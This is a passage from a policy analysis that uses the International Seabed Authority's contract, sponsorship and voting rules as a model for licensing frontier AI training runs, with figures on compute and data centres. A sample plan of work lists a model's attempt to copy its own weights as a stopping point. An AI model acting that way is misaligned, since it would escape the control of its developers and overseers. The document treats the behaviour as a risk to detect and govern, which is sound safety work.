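Frontier models learn from text and images that much of humanity produced, so humanity might have a claim on the models even if companies own the chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) develops a version of this idea. It draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities had often successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and pastures under rules they made themselves. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody must still curate it, host it and record where it came from. That work takes money and labour, and people who use the data without contributing can exhaust those who maintain it. Data, weights and computing facilities might therefore all need the kinds of rules that Ostrom found in successful commons.

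Those rules fit an international licensing body poorly. Ostrom's communities had clear boundaries, and most people affected by the rules could help change them. Garrido-Merchán presents this kind of self-government as an alternative to both markets and state regulation, but a treaty council would consist of governments. Writers, artists and publishers also already hold copyright in much of the data.

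Belfield suggests in passing that the data commons might be analogous to genetic resources. The analogy is apt, since the value of a deep-sea organism may lie in a genetic sequence that anyone can copy. It is also discouraging, because the Convention's definition of resources covers only minerals and the United States has explicitly opposed treating marine genetic resources as common heritage.

Even if states accepted that training data was a commons, that would give them a reason to ask developers for payment or for access to their models, but not a reason to stop a dangerous run by a developer that had paid for all its data. The argument supports sharing the benefits of AI much better than it supports requiring permission to train it.

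Shared risk is a stronger ground for licensing. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Ostrom was answering, described a herder who gains the full value of each extra animal on a common pasture but bears only a fraction of the damage. A frontier developer may be in a similar position, since it collects the revenue from a powerful model while people everywhere bear part of the risk. This justifies requiring permission before training, no matter who owns the chips or where they are.

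Governments have not accepted this reasoning as a basis for common heritage. In 1980 experts advising two UN bodies proposed that states recognise the Earth's atmosphere as part of the common heritage of mankind. Mirasola reports that at least developed states have opposed nearly all attempts to extend the doctrine to the environment, forests, food systems and biodiversity. States routinely license other activities with cross-border risks, such as nuclear power, without giving an international body the final decision.

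International law can also address shared risk by placing duties on the state where the activity happens. Völkerrechtsblog cites the *Pulp Mills* case, in which the International Court of Justice treated environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law. The case concerned industrial plants on Uruguay's side of a river it shares with Argentina. Argentina had a legitimate interest in how Uruguay assessed the plants, even though it owned neither them nor the land under them. Applying the same duty to AI would be a large step, because the law developed around pollution. If states took that step, each would have to assess dangerous training runs on its territory and consult other states about them, but they would still need a treaty to give an international body a veto.

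Mirasola proposes understanding common heritage as a public trust. In American law, a state government holds certain natural resources, such as navigable waters and the land beneath them, in trust for public use. It may manage them but cannot dispose of them as a private owner could. In the best-known case, *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Illinois* (1892), the Supreme Court held that the Illinois legislature had violated this trust by handing part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway. Mirasola turns the doctrine into four questions for anyone designing an institution: what is held in trust, for whom, who looks after it and by what means, and how the beneficiaries can act if the trustee fails them.

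The approach avoids the old dispute over whether mankind literally owns the seabed, and Mirasola applies it to mining in outer space. The doctrine does not fit AI, because it covers natural resources that a government holds by sovereign right, and no government holds the world's chips or model weights in that way. Public safety is a goal of nearly all regulation, and calling it trust property would not create any new legal power.

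In its strongest American form, the public trust doctrine lets citizens challenge a state's decisions about water and public land. An AI treaty could likewise let countries without frontier developers, or perhaps public-interest groups, challenge a licence before a tribunal. Their governments would have agreed to that right when they created the licensing body. The doctrine is a good guide to how such a body should behave, but it cannot give the body its authority.

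### What a licensing body could control

If states did agree to license training, large data centres would be the obvious place to apply the rules. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average electricity demand of about 800. Colossus 2 in Memphis was second at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site has computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite and drone images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. It had no right to inspect anything, so a treaty body could produce estimates at least as good.

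Ownership of compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A regulator could therefore require the companies that rent out chips to check for a licence before providing enough capacity for a frontier run. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers report large uses of compute and that governments keep an international register of AI chips. A more demanding option would require several parties to consent before a risky run could start.

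The system would have to keep up with very fast growth. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, in two years today's largest data centre would have less than a tenth of the record capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of newly added chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

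Growth also helps a regulator. If additions keep rising 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest twelve months will make up about 60 per cent of all the capacity ever installed. A rule that applied only to new chips, such as a requirement for built-in meters, would therefore cover most of the world's capacity after about a year. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form good enough for regulation, including on-chip metering, cryptographic proof that a run followed the rules, and ways to verify this without exposing private information.

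Without these tools, a regulator can see a data centre much more easily than what happens inside it. An H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, at which Colossus 2 could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in two and a half hours. Real runs achieve only part of that speed, but even at a third of it, Colossus 2 would need less than eight hours. Grok 4, the largest known training run in one of Epoch AI's summaries, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Colossus 2 could perform in about 16 days at that slower rate. A regulator could not use satellite pictures to distinguish such a run from two weeks of answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need the operator's records and a way to check that they were accurate.

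A regulator would also have to watch more than the best-known developers. Epoch AI observes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading laboratories. Some of that compute is in small facilities or in use for other work, but a newcomer with enough money could rent part of it for a large training run.

### What a training licence would miss

Copied weights are the most serious gap in licensing training runs. The model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example would take about 190 years to train on a single H100 at full speed. But its weights, stored at two bytes each, would occupy 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight H100s could run it. Even a regulator with perfect control over training could not use that control to stop a thief from running a copy.

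The developer may also publish the weights. Open release lets researchers examine a model and lets small companies adapt it, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A licence could forbid publication or require strong security. The body could punish a developer that broke those conditions but could not restore control over the model. By contrast, a miner who breaks the rules takes a fixed quantity of metal, which other miners cannot reproduce from a sample.

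Better algorithms gradually bring capable models below a fixed compute threshold. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would require licences for more developers and more harmless work. Sastry and colleagues list this progress among the limits of controlling compute, and warn that some specialised models may be dangerous even if training them takes little compute. They sensibly recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, but this means that other laws must deal with such models.

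According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Lower running costs make stolen or published weights more valuable, since the holder can do more with the same few chips.

A training licence would also not cover computation that takes place after the run. A developer can improve a finished model's answers without changing its weights, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies and choosing the best result. Further training, such as rewarding the model for correct solutions, does change the weights, and a licensing body would have to decide whether to count that compute toward the original run's total. It probably should, since developers could otherwise stop just below the threshold and continue training in what they call a separate run.

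According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to serving users. In 2024, final training runs used less than half of the research and training share, with the rest going to experiments and other work. If 2025 was similar, a licence for final runs would have covered less than a quarter of the company's compute.

States could close part of this gap by licensing large data centres whatever they are used for, as ControlAI's compute licence would. Operators would then be accountable for experiments and everyday use as well as training. Someone running copied weights on a single server would still be outside the licensing system.

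## From application to contract: the plan of work

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a company registered on the Pacific island of Nauru, applied to the Authority in March 2008 for a contract to explore for nodules and received one in July 2011. Its application went through nearly every step of the procedure. NORI was also a new company with no record of its own, probably the hardest kind of applicant to assess.

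NORI applied under regulations the Council adopted in 2000. The International Seabed Authority (2013) later amended them, keeping the basic procedure but raising the fee.

### Filing the application

Any applicant except a member state or the Enterprise must include in its application a certificate from its sponsoring state. The minister who signed NORI's certificate for Nauru also sat on the company's board and signed its written undertaking to the Authority. Every applicant gives such an undertaking, in which it accepts the Authority's rules as enforceable, submits to its control, and promises to carry out the contract in good faith.

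The application fee is now $500,000. The Authority refunds whatever it does not spend on processing, and can charge up to 10 per cent more if its costs are higher. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2025), the company Impossible Metals Bahrain paid the full amount on the day it filed, 8 September 2025.

A company must normally submit three years of audited accounts. NORI had none because it was incorporated only 19 days before it applied. The regulations let a new company provide a pro forma balance sheet certified by one of its own officials instead, and NORI did so. According to the Commission's report (International Seabed Authority, 2011), NORI guaranteed a minimum budget of $10 million and proposed to borrow the money. To show technical ability, NORI pointed to team members who had led four consortia that tested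 nodule collectors in the 1970s.

UK Seabed Resources, which applied in 2012, was also new but had a rich parent company. The International Seabed Authority's *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2012) lists three years of accounts from Lockheed Martin's British holding company among its evidence. When a state applies, it only has to certify that it has the money. These checks can exclude applicants with no credible means of exploring, but they reveal little about who would pay for serious damage.

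Some early investors avoided most of this scrutiny. Under the 1994 Agreement, a group that had done substantial work before the Convention took effect counted as qualified if its sponsor certified that the group had spent $30 million, at least a tenth of it on the site it wanted. Registered pioneer investors, which had claimed sites under an interim scheme, had 36 months to request approval, and the Agreement deemed their plans approved. Existing frontier developers would surely ask an AI licensing body for similar terms. The body should refuse, because past spending on training is poor evidence that the next run will be safe.

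The plan of work describes the exploration programme, with a detailed schedule and yearly budget for the first five years. It also includes environmental studies and a preliminary assessment of harm. NORI wanted to explore four blocks of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, covering 74,830 square kilometres. Earlier applicants had surveyed these blocks and handed them over to the Authority, so the Enterprise had first refusal, which it declined.

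### Review by the Commission

The Secretary-General acknowledges an application within 30 days and puts it on the agenda of the Legal and Technical Commission's next meeting. The Commission first checks that the applicant has followed the regulations, given the required undertakings, shown that it has enough money and skill, and fulfilled any earlier contracts. It then decides whether the plan of work would protect human health and the marine environment, and keep installations out of essential sea lanes and heavily fished waters.

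If the application passes, the Commission must recommend approval unless a specific bar applies. It cannot refuse just because it thinks there are already enough contractors. The bars cover sites that overlap another nodule contract, sites that the Council has closed because of environmental risk, and states that already hold too much seabed. A state holds too much when its holdings exceed 30 per cent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the site, or amount to 2 per cent of the part of the Area open to ordinary applications. Read literally, this limit counts only plans that include exploitation. No state has such a plan, so the limit cannot yet have stopped any state from collecting exploration contracts.

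If an application fails, the applicant gets written reasons and 45 days to amend it. If the Commission still won't recommend approval, the applicant has another 30 days to argue its case.

The Commission discussed NORI's application on four days in May 2008 without reaching consensus. A year later the company asked for a postponement, citing the world economy and other concerns. By the time NORI submitted an update in April 2011, its former owner, Nautilus Minerals, had given up its stake, and two Nauruan foundations held equal shares. The Commission heard a presentation from the company, asked questions, and divided into small groups to examine the details. After three days of closed meetings in July, it recommended approval.

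Other applications have moved at different speeds. UK Seabed Resources received its recommendation within eight weeks of filing. Impossible Metals Bahrain changed its application while the Commission was considering it. Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026) reports that the Commission put off the updated version until its 32nd session, in 2027. By then the company will have waited well over a year.

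### The vote in the Council

The Council approved NORI's plan on 19 July 2011 (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to a request for approval*, 2011), only eight days after the date of the Commission's report. The Council had very little room to do otherwise.

Under paragraph 11 in section 3 of the 1994 Agreement's annex, the Council must approve any plan the Commission recommends unless enough members vote to reject it. Rejection requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each chamber. Groups A, B and C, with four seats each, are separate chambers, and the developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth. Developed states in group E belong to no chamber.

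If all 36 Council members vote, opponents need at least 24 votes to reject the plan, including at least three from each four-member chamber. If two members of one such chamber support the plan, the chamber is tied and the plan is not rejected, even if the other 34 members, or 94 per cent of the Council, vote against it. A single supporter is enough if two other members of the chamber abstain, assuming that abstaining members do not count as voting.

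If the Commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but it must follow its ordinary procedure for questions of substance.

| | Commission recommends approval | Commission recommends refusal, or makes no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council takes no decision | The plan is approved, normally after 60 days | The plan is not approved |
| If the Council votes | Rejection needs two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber | Approval needs two-thirds, with no chamber's majority opposed |
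| Smallest group that can decide the result | Two supporters in a four-member chamber | Three opponents in a four-member chamber |

The Commission's decision therefore matters a great deal. It tries to reach consensus but can decide by a simple majority of members present and voting. Thirty of its 41 members took part in the July 2026 session, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). With that attendance, 16 experts could make a recommendation that 34 governments could not overturn.

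Investors wanted this presumption because they feared that governments would reject sound applications for political or commercial reasons. It also answered Reagan's complaint about access to sites. Countries that export nickel or copper have an interest in keeping out new supply, and they have their own chamber, but under paragraph 11 they cannot block a recommended plan alone. The states with the largest seabed investments also have a chamber, and two of them can rescue a plan there. Paragraph 11 does not stop a sponsoring state from voting on its own company's application.

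The main criticism is that the rule hands political decisions to technical experts. *Ready to Regulate?*, by Bosco, Jaeckel and Singh, draws on more than a dozen confidential interviews and finds that the Council regularly defers to the Commission. It describes a trend of "burden-shifting", in which bodies with administrative or technical mandates drive policy. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision, because the Commission can say it only gave advice and the Council can say it had to accept that advice. Confidentiality makes this worse because only the Secretariat and the Commission may use an applicant's confidential data, so the governments on the Council vote without seeing it.

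The presumption has probably done little harm when applied to exploration. But paragraph 11 also covers plans of work for commercial mining, where the presumption is much harder to defend. States that want a moratorium could win two-thirds of the Council's seats and still fail to stop a mine that the Commission had recommended.

### The terms of the contract

After the Council approves a plan, the Secretary-General and the applicant sign a contract. The standard clauses are the same for every contractor, and the five-year programme and training programme are attached as schedules. These are the main terms for nodules:

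| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Area | No more than 150,000 square kilometres |
| Relinquishment | 20 per cent by the end of year 3, another 10 per cent by the end of year 5 and another 20 per cent after year 8, with an exemption for areas of 75,000 square kilometres or less |
| Duration | 15 years |
| Extensions | Up to five years each, on an application made at least six months before expiry |
| Spending | At least the amount in the programme each year |
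| Annual report | Due within 90 days of the end of the calendar year, with the year's work, spending and monitoring results |
| Periodic review | Every five years, jointly with the Secretary-General |
| Training | Places for the Authority's personnel and people from developing states |
| Later mining | Priority over other applicants for the same site and minerals |

Relinquishment is supposed to stop a company from holding more seabed than it can use. A contractor with the maximum area must give back half of it, leaving 75,000 square kilometres, and sites no larger than that are exempt. NORI's site is 170 square kilometres below the limit and the one Impossible Metals Bahrain wants is 239 below it, so neither company would have to give anything back. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The separate rules for other minerals have had more effect. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that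 Germany's geological institute gave up 75 per cent of its sulphide area and South Korea a third of its crust area, in reports that reached the Council in July 2026.

The time limit is weak too. The Council must extend a contract if the holder has tried in good faith to comply but either could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control or faces economic conditions that do not justify mining. While there are no exploitation rules, almost any diligent contractor can argue that it qualifies. Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026) reports that the Commission recommended approving six of eight extension requests early in the year. The Commission recommended three more in July, including NORI's.

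Many contractors have slowed down. The Commission's chair told the Council in July that contractors often spent far less than they had projected, and that they blamed the lack of exploitation rules. A contractor may change its programme and budget with the Authority's consent, which the Authority may not unreasonably withhold. The contractor can therefore keep its priority for the site cheaply, by doing modest work, while it waits for better prices or clearer rules. The Council can withdraw that priority if the contractor ignores written notices about its failings, but only after a hearing and a chance to go to court.

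The training clause has produced more tangible results. NORI offered training places to at least eight people from developing states, and UK Seabed Resources to at least ten. In July 2026 the Commission chose 35 trainees from 339 applicants for ten contractors' programmes. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Secretary-General said in March that programmes supported by the Authority had trained more than 1,000 people since 1994. A frontier AI developer could similarly train safety testers from countries that have few.

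### A plan of work for a training run

A seabed contract sets a minimum amount of work because the Authority wants contractors to explore their sites, whereas a training licence would set a maximum. The developer could train less than planned or abandon the run, but would need permission to exceed the maximum.

Take a hypothetical run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly larger than the one that produced Grok 4. On 200,000 H100 chips working at a third of their theoretical speed, it would take about 104 days. Its plan of work might look like this:

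| Item | What the plan would fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum compute | Total operations, including later training of the same model | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Sites | Every data centre, its operator and the chips it may use | Two named sites with 200,000 H100s between them |
| Security | Where the weights are stored and who can copy them | No full copy outside the two sites, and two people to approve any transfer |
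| Planned tests | What testers look for, who they are and when they test | Outside testers at 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and at least every four weeks |
| Stopping points | Results that oblige the developer to pause | Substantial help in making a biological weapon, or an attempt to copy its own weights |
| Reporting | Routine figures and urgent incidents | Weekly compute totals from the site operators, and incidents within 24 hours |

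The tests come each time the compute doubles because a model's abilities tend to depend on the proportional increase in compute. If training ran at a steady speed, they would fall on days 13, 26, 52 and 104. The last gap is more than seven weeks, so the plan also needs a limit on the time between tests.

The stopping points are the most valuable part of the plan and the hardest to write. Agreeing on them beforehand would prevent an argument about what counts as dangerous while thousands of expensive chips stand idle. If every test result fell below the agreed limits, the run would continue without a new decision; otherwise, the developer would pause, secure the weights and wait for the licensing body. But a half-trained model may do badly on a test that the finished model would pass easily, because developers usually add further training and tools at the end. Testers would need permission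 to add some of both before drawing conclusions.

Several of the Authority's clauses would transfer well to AI licences. A contractor must submit an emergency plan before it starts work and hold periodic exercises. An AI licence could likewise require developers to practise stopping a training run and locking down the weights. The Authority keeps equipment designs confidential, but not the data it needs to write environmental and safety rules. An AI body could protect algorithms and chip layouts in the same way while sharing the test results that other regulators need. Contractors also may not suggest in a prospectus or advertisement that the Authority has expressed an opinion on the nodules at their site. Developers should face a similar ban, since they would be tempted to present a training licence as proof that their model was safe.

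The clause on priority should not be carried over to AI licensing. It rewards a miner for the cost and risk of finding a good site, but giving a developer priority for release would put pressure on the licensing body to approve a model because it had approved the training. The results of training are the best evidence about whether to release a model, so the body should make the release decision afresh.

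Plans would also need to change more often than seabed plans do. Developers adjust their data and methods during a run, and requiring approval for every adjustment would be burdensome. They could just report small changes, but would need new approval to raise the maximum compute, add a site, weaken security or skip a test.

### Licensing each run or licensing the developer

Exploration contracts last too long, and take too long to approve, to suit AI training runs. In the 15 years of one contract, a developer could complete more than 50 consecutive 104-day runs, about 17 of them before the first five-year review. Even the eight weeks that the Commission needed for UK Seabed Resources would be more than half the length of a run. An application that just missed one of the Commission's sessions could wait longer for the next than the run would take.

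One solution is to license each run. The body would judge a specific plan, with a known amount of compute and known sites, and could tighten its conditions as it learned more. On Belfield's figures, it would receive at most about 20 applications a year, which would be manageable. At the Authority's fee, 20 applications would bring in $10 million, and frontier developers could afford to pay much more. But a licence for a run would not cover a developer's experiments or its internal use of finished models, and a developer could present one large project as several modest runs.

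Licensing the developer would cover these gaps. The body could examine a company once, checking its security, testing staff and procedures for stopping work, instead of doing so for each model. But the licence would permit models whose abilities nobody could yet predict. Withdrawing it would also threaten the company's entire business, so regulators might hesitate even when they had good reason to act.

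The seabed procedure examines the applicant and its plan in a single decision, which leads to a 15-year contract. An AI body would do better to separate them. A developer could hold a licence covering security and competence, valid for perhaps two years, and submit a short plan for each large run. The body could then decide on each plan in two or three weeks, since it would already know the company. It should review the licence whenever the company changes hands. NORI's owner changed between its first application and its contract, and a new owner could change a developer's attitude to safety just as quickly.

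### Approval or refusal by default

There are two good arguments for presuming approval in AI. Governments on an AI council would often be judging competitors of their own companies, and could vote down a rival's run while claiming to worry about safety. Delay would also be expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 200,000 of them cost about $9.6 million a day, or $576 million over the Authority's 60-day period. The developer would lose less than that if it used the chips for other work in the meantime, but it would still have a good reason to want a deadline.

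Copying paragraph 11 would still be reckless. If the home states of frontier developers had a four-member chamber, the applicant's own government and one ally could force through a run that every other member considered dangerous. Approving applications automatically when no decision is made in time is also unsuitable, because an overworked regulator would license runs it had not had time to examine. There are usually years to notice that an exploration contract was wrongly approved, but a training run may finish before the next meeting.

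Whether the default is approval or refusal could depend on how far a run goes beyond what testers already understand. If a developer planned to use similar methods and no more than, for example, twice the compute of a model that had passed its tests, the body could presume approval and have to give reasons for refusing. For a larger jump, or a substantially new method, the developer would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, and the application would be refused if the body made no decision. Compute is an imperfect guide to risk, so the experts would need the power to move a run into the stricter category.

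In the stricter category, a positive recommendation from the experts should be necessary but not sufficient. The council could still reject the plan by a simple majority of all its members. The applicant's home state would abstain, and no chamber could block the rejection. To keep members from rejecting plans for commercial reasons, the council would have to base a refusal on published safety criteria, and the developer could appeal to a tribunal. The 1994 Agreement already provides for dispute settlement when a plan of work is rejected.

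Industrial countries obtained paragraph 11 in the 1994 bargain, and states with frontier developers would probably insist on something similar. A fast decision and a fair appeal would be reasonable concessions, but a guarantee that two friendly votes can prevent the rejection of any application would defeat the purpose of licensing.

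## Sponsoring states and control of the company

A private contractor's contract with the Authority commits it to its plan of work and to the Authority's rules, and the national law of its sponsoring state should compel it to honour that commitment. The Convention requires a sponsor because a treaty binds only the states that join it, while a company answers to national law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), through its Seabed Disputes Chamber, set out this reasoning in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

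The sponsoring state must ensure that the contractor keeps to the contract, though the state is not a party to it. No state has to sponsor anyone, even its own nationals. A member state that explores on its own account needs no sponsor, since the treaty already binds it.

A company needs the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals "effectively control" the company, that state must sponsor it too. Most current arguments about sponsorship concern this second requirement.

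### The 2011 advisory opinion

Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, sponsored NORI's application in 2008, assuming it could protect itself against most of the possible costs. It later became less sure, and in March 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber how far a sponsor's liability went. Nauru argued that a state allowing a mine on land generally risks only what it already has, whereas the sponsor of a seabed mine could end up "losing more than it actually has".

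The Council rejected Nauru's detailed questions and put three questions to the Chamber in more abstract terms in May 2010. It asked what duties a sponsor has, how far it is liable when its contractor breaks the rules, and what measures it must take. Twelve states sent written statements. The eleven judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011) describes the opinion as the Chamber's first decision.

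A sponsor's main duty is due diligence. It must make its best possible efforts to see that its contractor obeys the rules, but it does not guarantee that the contractor will. The standard rises with the risk, so mining demands more diligence than exploration. It also changes over time, because new scientific knowledge can make once-adequate measures inadequate.

ITLOS also listed direct obligations, which a sponsor owes whatever its contractor does. The most important are to

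- help the Authority control activities in the Area;
- take precautions when there are plausible signs of risk, even if the science is incomplete;
- apply best environmental practices;
- ensure that the contractor guarantees it can carry out emergency orders, or else help the Authority to act;
- let people harmed by pollution seek compensation in the sponsor's courts;
- see that the contractor assesses environmental impacts.

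A sponsor must meet these duties through laws and administrative measures. A private agreement with the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders might never see it and could not enforce it. The laws should be in force throughout the contract, but a company can get its contract before its sponsor has passed them. Nauru adopted its International Seabed Minerals Act in 2015, four years after NORI's contract began.

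Nauru had hoped for some allowance for poor countries, but the Chamber held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general duties and liability. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were lightest. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a reference to the flags of convenience under which many shipowners register their vessels. The one exception is that states must take precautions "according to their capabilities", so the Authority can expect more precautions from Germany than from Tonga.

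The Chamber's answer on liability was more favorable to sponsors. A sponsor is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. The Chamber rejected some governments' argument that sponsors should cover whatever a contractor could not pay, because it found no basis for this in the Convention.

Suppose that a contractor with $10 million, the minimum budget NORI guaranteed in its application, does $500 million of damage:

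| What went wrong | Contractor pays | Sponsor owes | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor broke the rules despite proper supervision | $10 million | Nothing | $490 million |
| The contractor broke the rules and the sponsor was negligent, but the negligence did not cause the damage | $10 million | Nothing | $490 million |
| The sponsor's negligence let the contractor cause the damage | $10 million | Up to $490 million | Whatever the sponsor cannot pay |
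| Nobody broke any rule | Nothing | Nothing | $500 million |

The last row follows from the Convention, which makes contractors liable only for wrongful acts. Pecoraro and Shah (2026), in *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining*, add that even measuring the damage may be very difficult because so little is known about deep-sea life.

The opinion therefore gave Nauru a fairly easy way to protect itself from liability, since a state that passes sound laws and enforces them owes nothing for its contractor's misconduct. Victims would bear any uncovered damage, and the Chamber twice suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to compensate them. The draft exploitation regulations provide for a compensation fund, but they are not yet in force.

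### Nauru, Tonga and Bahrain

Two Nauruan foundations owned NORI when it got its contract, but by March 2026 it had a foreign owner. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026) records Greenpeace International describing NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, which Tonga sponsors, as wholly owned subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian-based firm. The parent company can therefore direct both contractors, while two small Pacific governments are responsible for supervising them.

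That supervision came under scrutiny after the parent's American subsidiary asked the United States for permission to mine. The Authority asked its contractors about possible breaches of their obligations. In March, Nauru and Tonga told the Council that they had strong domestic laws and had met their duties as sponsors. They also questioned how the Legal and Technical Commission had singled out contractors. The Council reminded sponsors of their duty of due diligence and asked the Secretary-General to find out how the sponsors concerned would make their contractors comply. In July it again urged sponsors to report non-compliance and what they had done about it. By then both contractors had taken the Authority to court.

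Nauru and Tonga were entitled to demand a fair procedure. But a sponsor's first direct obligation is to help the Authority control the sponsored contractor, and in this dispute the two governments mostly defended their contractors. The United States, which is an observer at the Authority, sided with Nauru.

Impossible Metals Bahrain, whose application the Commission has postponed until 2027, has an American parent. The United States is not a party to the Convention and cannot sponsor companies, so an American company needs a subsidiary in a member state. Lockheed Martin used a British subsidiary for UK Seabed Resources. Pecoraro and Shah see this practice as a way around the limits on companies from non-member states, and note that companies from member states have now begun using subsidiaries in non-member states. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, urged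 the Council in July to reject the Bahraini application.

Small states have a good argument for sponsoring foreign-owned companies. Nauru told the Authority in 2010 that, like many developing countries, it lacked the money and technology to mine the deep sea. It could take part only by working with private companies, much as poor countries use foreign investment to develop industries on land. The Convention promises to promote developing countries' participation, and a rule that every contractor must have local capital and engineers would confine the industry to rich countries and China. It would also be odd to forbid Nauru an arrangement that the United Kingdom was free to make with Lockheed Martin.

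This argument justifies giving small states a share in the industry, but it does not show that they can supervise contractors. The Maui Nui Makai Network, a Hawaiian community group, told the Council in July that contractors might take advantage of Pacific states that lacked the practical means to control them. A government that depends on its contractor for income and expertise also cannot easily threaten it. Small states could keep their role and their income if a second state, or inspectors shared by several sponsors, helped them supervise.

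### The dispute over effective control

The Convention does not define effective control. Macchi (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining*, finds that the Authority mainly looks for regulatory control, meaning that a state controls a company if the company is subject to its laws. A multinational can then choose its sponsor by registering a subsidiary in a willing country. An economic reading would look instead at who owns and finances the company. The difference is large for the companies discussed here:

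| Company | Sponsors needed on a regulatory reading | Sponsors needed on an economic reading |
|---|---|---|
| NORI | Nauru | Nauru and Canada |
| UK Seabed Resources, when it applied in 2012 | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and United States |
| Impossible Metals Bahrain | Bahrain | Bahrain and United States |

On the economic reading, the last two companies could not get contracts at all while the United States stayed outside the Convention.

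After several inconclusive sessions, delegates turned to a third reading in July 2026. The Netherlands and Canada presented a draft standard based on a "factual" approach, under which control depends on who actually directs the company. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the standard would define types of controller, specify what information applicants must provide and set out steps for the Commission to assess it. Delegates supported the general approach but had not begun to negotiate the text. One regional group wanted the Commission to consider ownership, voting rights, financing and anyone who influences key decisions, and to repeat the review throughout the contract. A delegate raised the case of a parent company that overrules the instructions of its subsidiary's home state.

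The factual approach seems the best of the three. The regulatory reading makes the second requirement almost redundant, because a company's state of nationality will nearly always have legal power over it. Share ownership is easier to check than influence, but a lender or a supplier of essential equipment can sometimes control a company without owning it. Repeated reviews are also sensible because ownership can change, as NORI's did.

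A finding that Canada controlled NORI would require Canada to supervise the company too. The Chamber held that several sponsors of one contractor are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can recover the whole loss from any of them. Canada could also end the project by refusing to sponsor it, and small states have reason to fear giving rich countries that veto. In July one delegate asked that the new standard's evidence requirements not impose extra costs on developing countries, and a few others pointed out that the Commission would need experts in company law.

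### Parent companies and monopolies

A parent company can normally lose only what it has invested in a subsidiary, so it could let an underfunded contractor go bankrupt after an accident. In March 2026 the Netherlands proposed that parents sign statements accepting joint and several liability for damage by their subsidiaries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports broad support in the Council for closing this gap. Some members doubted that the statements would fit national company law, or asked how they would apply to state-owned companies, joint ventures and the Enterprise.

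The draft regulations of November 2024 already included a form for such a statement, which the Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Pew Charitable Trust's Commentary on the Revised Consolidated Text* (2025) reproduces. In July 2026 the Council's president postponed discussion of the form. The wider rules on liability were also unsettled, and two delegations offered to lead a working group on them.

Parent liability is probably the most useful reform available, because it would make the company that expects the profits pay for the damage. It would help little if the parent were also short of money, or if a claimant could not enforce a judgment in the parent's home country, so compulsory insurance and a compensation fund would still be necessary. Parent liability would also not cover damage that no contractor caused wrongfully, unless states changed that part of the rules too.

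Complicated ownership also weakens the limits on how much seabed anyone may hold. The existing anti-monopoly rule counts the holdings of each sponsoring state, so contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga count separately even if one company owns both contractors. The relinquishment rule has a similar weakness. NORI's site is just small enough to be exempt, and Tonga Offshore Mining's is about the same size, so their parent can keep nearly 150,000 square kilometres. A single contractor with that much would have to return half.

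In July delegates supported a general provision against monopolies in the draft exploitation regulations, with the details in separate standards. One delegate pointed out that contractors and their subsidiaries, as well as states, can build a monopoly. A regional group wanted the Commission to look at both direct and indirect concentration of control. An observer organisation suggested considering the volume of minerals produced, the number and size of contracts, and any arrangement that gave one person disproportionate influence over them. Delegates had not settled what "controlled by the applicant" means, and one asked whether the general provision was consistent with the Convention. They also discussed what should happen when a contractor changes owner or nationality, and one delegate wanted any resulting termination to require a Council decision rather than happen automatically.

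### Certifying states instead of licensing developers

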